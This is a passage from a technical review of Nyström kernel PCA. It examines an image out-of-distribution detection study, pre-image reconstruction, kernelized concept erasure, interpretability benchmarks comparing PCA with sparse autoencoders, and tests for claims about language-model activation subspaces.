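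k(x, y) = exp(−γ ‖x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖‖²) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between x and y, so the kernel ignores length. Fang and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, unfamiliar images tend to produce vectors of a different length from familiar ones, so subtracting the mean of the familiar vectors puts the unfamiliar ones in a misleading position. Second, distances separate the two groups better after scaling, and a Gaussian kernel uses distances.

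They chose the 2,048 landmarks with a score that they call energy:

E(x) = T log Σ exp(f_i(x)/T)

Here f_i(x) is the classifier's raw output for class i and T is a constant. Low energy usually means no class stands out. They chose the training images with the lowest energy, reasoning that these lie near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where uniform sampling leaves gaps.

Fang and colleagues say that faithful approximation is no longer the main concern when landmarks are chosen this way. The theorems about random landmarks don't apply to this rule, because it always picks the same images, but the exact formulas for the empirical error still hold.

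For unfamiliar images, they used photographs from four other collections: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar test images and measured the percentage of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. They also report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a larger error than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 95% on the first measure and 50% on the AUROC. The table shows averages over the four collections for ResNet-50.

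| Method | Unfamiliar images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| PCA after scaling to length one | 58.4% | 83.9% |
| Cosine-Gaussian kernel, high-energy landmarks | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| Cosine-Gaussian kernel, uniform landmarks | 49.9% | 87.2% |
| Cosine-Gaussian kernel, random Fourier features | 48.6% | 87.5% |
| Cosine-Gaussian kernel, low-energy landmarks | 38.2% | 91.0% |

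Scaling the vectors to length one, which needs neither a Gaussian kernel nor landmarks, brought the largest gain, 26 percentage points. Adding the Gaussian kernel with uniform landmarks brought another 8 points, and choosing low-energy landmarks brought 12 more. With high-energy landmarks, the Gaussian kernel made almost no difference. The low-energy version did worse on Textures, where it accepted 13.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 8.3% for PCA on the scaled vectors.

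The advantage of Nyström features over random Fourier features for detection came from the low-energy rule, which uses the classifier's outputs, while random features do not. With that rule, 1,024 landmarks outperformed 4,096 random features. Fang and colleagues conclude that Nyström features are better because they depend on the data, but the uniform landmarks don't support this, since they did slightly worse than random features.

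The advantage also varied with the network and the dataset:

- For a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, low-energy landmarks accepted 20.1% of unfamiliar images and random features 32.1%.
- For a small classifier trained in the same way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images, the two were almost equal, at 7.6% and 7.4%.
- For a vision transformer, the low-energy version accepted 41.9%, worse than several simpler methods. Combining it with random features lowered this to 32.2%, the best result, but four competing methods still had a higher AUROC.

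Linear methods can also come close to Nyström kernel PCA when combined with other techniques, such as clipping extreme feature values, which helps most detectors. With one such technique, a refined version of linear PCA accepted 18.7% of unfamiliar images on ResNet-50, compared with 15.3% for Nyström kernel PCA.

One published result cannot be correct. For a Gaussian kernel without the scaling step, the paper reports that the Nyström version had an AUROC of 35.44% and accepted 38.15% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Rejecting the other 61.85% of unfamiliar images at that threshold implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.6185, or about 59%. The random-feature version without scaling performed at chance level, which could happen if the bandwidth were far too narrow for unscaled vectors. These two results therefore do not establish that a Gaussian kernel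 needs the scaling step.

### What the detection score leaves out

Fang and colleagues compute the detection score by mapping each image to its landmark coordinates ψ(x) and measuring the PCA reconstruction error there. The score therefore omits part of the full reconstruction error in feature space, namely the squared distance from φ(x) to the landmark span, which is 1 − ‖ψ(x)‖² for this kernel.

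This could matter most for very unfamiliar inputs. If an image has almost no similarity to any landmark, ψ(x) is close to zero and the image lies about as far from the landmark span as possible. But without centring, its detection score would also be close to zero, so it would look very familiar. With centring, every such image gets the same score, which depends only on the mean of the training data. Similarities don't fall this low at moderate bandwidths, and the good detection results suggest that the problem was not common in the tests. Including the missing part would take almost no extra computation, since the program already has ψ(x).

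Fang and colleagues also compared their approximate errors with those of exact kernel PCA and found only a marginal gap. But their formula for the exact error is wrong. It sums the squares of u_jᵀk(x) over the discarded components, where k(x) is the vector of similarities between x and all the training points. Each square should be divided by the eigenvalue ℓ_j, and the sum omits any part of φ(x) outside the span of the training data.

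For example, with a linear kernel, no centring, and training points (2, 0) and (0, ½), the first component lies along the horizontal axis. If we keep only that component, the new point (0, 3) is at distance 3 from the axis, but the formula gives 1.5. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the approximation is faithful.

### Running time on ImageNet features

Fang and colleagues measured how long it took to score one image on a single RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, excluding the time to run the network. They compared their methods with a detector that searches for the nearest training image.

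| Method | Stored points or features | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1,281,167 | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Random Fourier features | 4,096 | 0.46 ms | 93 MiB |
| Nyström | 2,048 | 0.21 ms | 83 MiB |

The Nyström version was about 74 times faster than the nearest-neighbour search and used about 1/250 of the memory. It was also about twice as fast as the random-feature version, but it used half as many landmarks as that version used random features, so the speed difference isn't evidence that a landmark takes less computation than a random feature. The comparison doesn't include linear PCA, which would need less computation than either version.

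Fitting the subspace is also feasible at this scale. With 2,048 landmarks and 2,048 features, computing the kernel columns and accumulating M takes about 1.1 × 10¹³ multiply-adds, or a tenth of a second at 10¹⁴ operations a second. The full kernel matrix would take up 6.6 TB.

Detection with landmarks worked well only when the retained components captured more than 99% of the variance in the landmark coordinates, which required keeping most of the components. A subspace that large is close to the whole landmark span, so the results are weak evidence about how well a few leading components would work. Detection was also more sensitive to the bandwidth with landmarks than with random features.

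### From image features to language-model activations

None of these experiments used activations from a language model. The computational results should carry over best, since the amount of computation depends only on the number of vectors, their dimension and the number of landmarks. Many activation sets contain about as many vectors as ImageNet's 1.28 million, though ResNet-50's features have half the dimension of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

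The accuracy results are harder to transfer to language models. Each ImageNet image gives one feature vector, so the experiments did not involve dependence between tokens of the same context. The features also came from just before the output of a network trained to separate 1,000 classes. When Fang and colleagues used features from earlier parts of ResNet-50, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar rose from 38.2% after the last of its four blocks to 61.6% after the third and about 80% after the first two. Interpretability researchers often study the middle layers of a language model, where classes may not be separated as clearly.

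The low-energy rule would also mean something different for a language model. The model produces a raw output for every possible next token, so a program could compute the same score. But many different words can often come next in ordinary text, so a low score need not mean that the input is unusual.

Scaling each vector to length one stops massive activations from dominating through their size, but a vector with one enormous coordinate still points almost entirely along that coordinate. The kernel would then treat such tokens as nearly identical, even if their other coordinates carried different information.

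## What feature-space error says about a model's representations

Kernel PCA measures its error in feature space, but a language model computes with activations. A low feature-space error does not guarantee that the retained components determine the original activation or carry information that the model uses. Both properties matter to anyone who wants to explain or change what a model does, but some uses don't require them. Fang and colleagues, for example, flagged unfamiliar images using the error alone.

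### Feature distance and activation distance

Under a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two images is

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Once a reconstruction is a few bandwidths away from the original activation, moving it farther away barely changes the feature distance. Two activations 3σ apart have a squared feature distance of 1.98. At 30σ apart, it is 2.00, only about 1% larger.

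A small error does limit how far away the reconstruction can be. Let e be the squared distance from φ(x) to its projection onto the subspace, without centring, and let x̂ be the activation whose image lies closest to that projection. The image of x lies at distance √e from the projection, so the image of x̂ is at least as close. The two images are then at most 2√e apart, which gives

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ σ √(−2 log(1 − 2e))

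The limit is 0.20σ for e = 0.01 and 0.91σ for e = 0.17, the error in an earlier example. For e of 0.5 or more, there is no limit. If σ is the median distance between activations, an error of 0.17 allows x̂ to be almost as far from x as a typical unrelated activation is. This is the worst case, and the actual distance may be much smaller.

The projection is almost never the image of an activation. Under a Gaussian kernel, every image has length one, while the projection has length √(1 − e), where e is the squared reconstruction error, so any error rules out an exact match. Other kernels can lose information even when the error is zero. The kernel (x·y)² sends x and −x to the same image, so even a perfect reconstruction in feature space does not determine the activation's sign. N'konzi and Klus (2026) prove in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* that distinct activations have distinct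 images whenever the feature space contains each coordinate of the activation as a function. The kernel (x·y + 1)² meets this condition.

### Methods for finding a pre-image

A pre-image is an activation whose image matches a given point in feature space, or comes closest to it. Mika and colleagues proposed the classical search for one in the late 1990s. Write the projection as a weighted sum Σ γ_i φ(z_i) of landmark images. For a Gaussian kernel, the closest activation z must satisfy

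z = Σ γ_i k(z, z_i) z_i / Σ γ_i k(z, z_i)

*Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition* (2012) gives this formula with a sum over all the data points. A program puts a first guess for z into the right-hand side, computes a new z and repeats. With m landmarks, each round takes only m kernel evaluations.

The result depends on the first guess. If two landmarks lie 4σ apart and have equal weights, a guess closer to one of them converges almost exactly to that one. A guess at the midpoint stays there, although the midpoint is the worst choice on the line between them. Some weights can also be negative, so the denominator may come close to zero and the next estimate may jump far away. Since each estimate is a combination of landmarks, it can reach only part of activation space when there are fewer than d landmarks.

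Kwok and Tsang (2004) avoid the iteration by computing the feature-space distances from the projection to a set of known points, converting these to distances in activation space, and looking for a position that fits them. The conversion becomes unreliable where the Gaussian kernel saturates. A squared feature distance of 1.978 corresponds to an activation distance of 3σ, and 1.9999 corresponds to 4.5σ, so an error of about 1% in the squared feature distance can lengthen the estimated activation distance by half. N'konzi and Klus describe a later result in which using the distance method to supply the first guess for the iterative method worked better than either method alone.

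A user can also learn the decoder by fitting a regression that predicts activations from their scores, with the dataset's own activations and scores as training examples. The scikit-learn library does this with kernel ridge regression. The user then has to choose a second kernel, and exact kernel ridge regression is also too computationally demanding for large datasets.

N'konzi and Klus derive a decoder that needs no second fit. Their decoder applies each component's weights to the centred activations instead of their images, which gives a vector b_j for component j, and reconstructs an activation with scores s_1, …, s_r as

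x̂ = x̄ + s_1b_1 + … + s_rb_r

where x̄ is the mean activation. With a linear kernel, this is the usual PCA reconstruction. In their experiments it performed about as well as earlier methods or much better, and took less computation.

The formula is equivalent to an ordinary linear regression from scores to activations, because the scores of different components are uncorrelated. The same regression applies to centred Nyström scores, with b_j equal to the average of s_j(x_i)(x_i − x̄) over the activation set, divided by the captured variance λ̃_j. Computing these coefficients for 10 million activations, 4,096 coordinates and 100 components takes about 4 × 10¹² multiply-adds, a small fraction of the computation needed to fit the subspace.

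But a linear decoder cannot reconstruct the activations used for fitting better than linear PCA does. Its reconstructions all lie in an r-dimensional flat subspace through the mean, and linear PCA finds the subspace of this kind with the smallest squared error. Kernel PCA therefore needs a non-linear decoder to reconstruct these activations better than linear PCA with the same number of components.

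### Kernelized concept erasure

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), an early use of Nyström features in interpretability, shows how much information can survive a small feature-space error. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors so thoroughly that no classifier could recover it. If removing a direction makes a concept unrecoverable, that direction is a plausible candidate for where the vectors encode the concept.

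The linear version is a game in which one player chooses a direction to remove from every vector and the other trains a linear classifier to predict gender from what is left. In the kernel version, both the direction and the classifier are weighted sums of the images of the N training points. Computing the objective directly requires on the order of N⁴ operations, which limits the training set to a few hundred examples.

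Ravfogel and colleagues replaced each vector with 1,024 Nyström features and solved the linear game on those features. This gave a projection in the approximate feature space, but passing the edited vectors to another program requires them in the original space. They therefore trained a small network, with hidden layers of 512 and 300 units, to edit the original vectors directly. They trained it to produce vectors whose Nyström features matched the projected ones and had no component along the removed direction.

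The main experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words by their position along the direction between "he" and "she". The erasure succeeded in the approximate feature space, where a linear classifier predicted the gender label with 50.6% accuracy, the same as always guessing the more common label. The editing network also matched its targets closely, with an average relative squared error of 1.8%.

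The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the edited vectors. The first column of results uses the same kernel and settings as the erasure. The others use new adversaries, including a network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Cubic polynomial kernel | Linear classifier | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 54% | 97% |
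| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 61% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 65% | 97% |

Erasure hindered most, but not all, adversaries that used the same kernel. With a Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), the adversary's accuracy at predicting gender was 49% at γ = 0.1 but 89% at γ = 0.2. No kernel protected much against the small network. Combining several kernels did not help either, and an adversary could recover gender by changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel.

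Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that no single kernel captures everything the vectors encode about gender. In principle, though, a Gaussian kernel should be enough, because the mean image of a distribution under this kernel determines the distribution. If the edited vectors for the two genders had equal mean images, no classifier could tell them apart. The 97% accuracy therefore means that the mean images still differed. The difference could lie in directions that 1,024 landmarks miss, or in the small errors of the editing network. Either is compatible with a low average error.

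The experiment is also a limited test of non-linear encoding. The labels come from a linear rule, and a linear classifier recovered them from the original vectors with over 99% accuracy. The Gaussian kernels were so wide that two perpendicular unit vectors had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.82. A kernel this wide behaves much like a linear one, so the results are weak evidence about narrower kernels.

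The edits did little damage to other information. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a second experiment, on biographies encoded by the language model BERT, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. One measure of gender stereotyping fell from 1.56 to 0.74, and the linear kernel reduced it as much as the others did. Ravfogel and colleagues also cite Vargas and Cotterell, who kernelized a PCA-based method for reducing gender bias in 2020 and found no improvement over the linear version.

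A concept's absence from a kernel PCA subspace is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it. Training a small network on the supposedly missing information is a check that takes little compute.

### High variance and meaning

Kernel PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on how often a feature appears as well as how strongly. A feature that is present on half of all tokens and shifts the activation by 2 units contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. A feature present on 1% of tokens must shift the activation by about 10 units to contribute as much. PCA therefore favours common features, such as punctuation, over rare ones, regardless of their importance to the model. Kernel PCA likewise favours common clusters over rare ones in feature space.

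Components must also be perpendicular, but a model's features need not be. If two features point 45 degrees apart, at least one component must mix them. When two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into different mixtures.

High-variance directions are sometimes meaningful, as with the leading component that Lu and colleagues found among role-playing characters. But they had first averaged over each character's answers, which removed much of the unrelated variation that would remain in PCA on unfiltered text.

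### Benchmarks against sparse autoencoders and supervised methods

Published benchmarks compare linear PCA, not kernel PCA, with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a single direction can detect a concept in text or steer a model towards it. It uses 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, for each of two layers in Google's open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. It reports AUROC for detection. For steering, another language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

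| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature with its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA, first component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA did worst of these methods at detection and nearly worst at steering. However, Wu and colleagues used only one component, fitted to texts that all contained the concept. Subtracting the mean activation removes the average shift caused by the concept, so the component captures whatever else varies most among those texts. Fitting it to texts with and without the concept made no significant difference, which suggests that the concept was rarely the largest source of variation there either. A component's sign is also arbitrary, so unless labels are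 used to choose it, a component that separates the texts perfectly could have an AUROC of 0.

The weak result for SAEs depended partly on how Wu and colleagues matched features to concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features in Gemma 2 9B using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. The selected features steered less well than prompting but about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored around 0.6 on this model. The researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result does not describe typical features. Poor matching may also handicap unlabelled principal components, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test PCA.

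PCA did better in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark from Mueller and colleagues that tests whether chosen features encode a particular variable in a model's computation. The test copies the features' values from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might copy their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, into the model's run on 17 + 25. If the features encode whether to carry the one, the model should output 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

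The next table shows results averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The first two variables come from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the third from two-digit addition. For every method except the supervised subspace, a learned mask selected which features to swap.

| Features | Answer letter | Position of answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised linear subspace | 88% | 74% | 54% |
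| Raw coordinates | 85% | 69% | 47% |
| Principal components | 84% | 72% | 37% |
| SAE features | 74% | 55% | 38% |

Principal components beat SAE features on both ARC variables and nearly tied with them on addition, and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. But the components had little advantage over raw coordinates. The mask also used labelled examples to select components, and it could select any of them, including those with low variance. The scores in *MIB* therefore show that a PCA basis can express these variables, but they don't show that the leading components contain them.

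*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on the same test. This is encouraging for non-linear features in general, but a method that can train a flexible map for the task has an advantage over kernel PCA, whose kernel fixes the map before any labels are used.

Comparing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) separates the choice of subspace from the choice of directions within it. Liu and Han rescaled activations to have equal variance in every direction, then looked for the directions along which the values were furthest from a normal distribution. They tested whether a few components were enough to classify texts in eight datasets, using GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs. Human annotators could give working labels to 142 of 150 randomly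 chosen ICA components.

Standard ICA with r components searches within the subspace of the first r principal components. Reconstruction error depends only on the subspace, so it is the same for both methods, even though the ICA directions proved more useful. A user could also apply ICA to kernel PCA scores, but could not use a theorem about reconstruction error to predict whether the new directions would be easier to interpret.

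### The case for PCA-like methods

SAEs are better when a researcher needs a large set of specific features, but training them takes far more computation than Nyström kernel PCA. Liu and Han report that each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's collection for the Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole collection required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Nyström kernel PCA on 10 million activations takes seconds of arithmetic per layer on a fast GPU, so it is practical to examine every layer or refit the subspace for a new dataset.

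PCA also has few settings and gives repeatable results. Once a researcher has chosen the number of components and how to scale the data, the same activations give the same components, apart from their signs and any ties in variance. SAEs start from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose (2026, cited by Jørgensen and Hansen) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Nyström kernel PCA falls between the two, because it has no training run that can reach different solutions, but the kernel, the bandwidth and the landmarks can all change the result.

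### Behavioural tests of a kernel subspace

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A claim that a kernel subspace captures what a model uses would need at least three kinds of test, all on contexts held out when fitting the subspace.

**Replacing activations.** Another test is to run the model with the activations at one layer replaced by their reconstructions and measure the change in its loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. The loss when every activation is replaced by the mean gives a scale for comparison. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.6 with reconstructions and 8.0 with the mean, the reconstructions recover (8.0 − 2.6) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the performance lost by using the mean. This percentage makes the reconstructions look better than they are, because a rise from 2.0 to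 2.6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13.5 equally likely tokens instead of 7.4. It is best to report the rise in loss alongside the percentage.

Linear PCA with the same number of components is the natural baseline. If kernel PCA does worse, the cause may be the decoder rather than the subspace. One can check this by training a second decoder of the same type on all m landmark coordinates ψ(x). If its reconstructions also degrade the model's performance, the test provides little evidence about the r components.

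**Steering along components.** Change one score and see whether the model's output changes as the interpretation of that component predicts. Decoding the changed scores directly would also introduce the decoder's error. Jørgensen and Hansen use a procedure for SAEs that avoids this by adding the original reconstruction error back. For a kernel decoder D and scores s, the equivalent is

x_new = x + D(s + change) − D(s)

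A zero change leaves the activation as it was. If D is the linear decoder above, the formula adds the same multiple of b_j to every activation, so the intervention is ordinary linear steering and cannot follow a curve.

A second approach needs no decoder. Without centring, the score on a component is a weighted sum Σ β_i k(x, z_i) of similarities to the landmarks. For a Gaussian kernel, the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest is

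Σ β_i k(x, z_i)(z_i − x) / σ²

This direction changes from one activation to the next, so a path of small steps along it can curve to follow the data. Its magnitude shrinks towards zero far from every landmark, where the score no longer changes with the activation. The polynomial kernels that Raval and colleagues used for steering do not saturate in this way.

A steering test also needs comparisons with random directions, linear PCA components and differences between class means, using changes of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always reduced how well the model followed instructions, so a test should measure this damage as well as the intended effect. They chose the steering strength on one set of instructions and measured the result on another.

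Fitting the subspace twice, with different landmark samples A and B, shows how stable it is. Let W_A and W_B hold the weights that express each set of r components in terms of its landmark images, and let K_AB be the matrix of kernel values between the two landmark samples. The inner products between the two sets of components are the entries of W_AᵀK_ABW_B. The sum of their squares divided by r is an overlap score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of a component's squared length lies outside the other subspace. With m landmarks in each sample, computing the score from the two fits takes m² kernel evaluations and some matrix products.

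The subspace may be stable even when individual components are not, so anyone who interprets single components should also compare them individually. Components from different kernels lie in different feature spaces, so their inner products are undefined. A user can instead compute both sets of scores on the same new activations and measure how well a linear regression predicts one set from the other.

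Stability is necessary for an interpretation but not sufficient. A direction created by massive activations would probably reappear in every landmark sample and under many kernels, yet carry little information about the content of the text.
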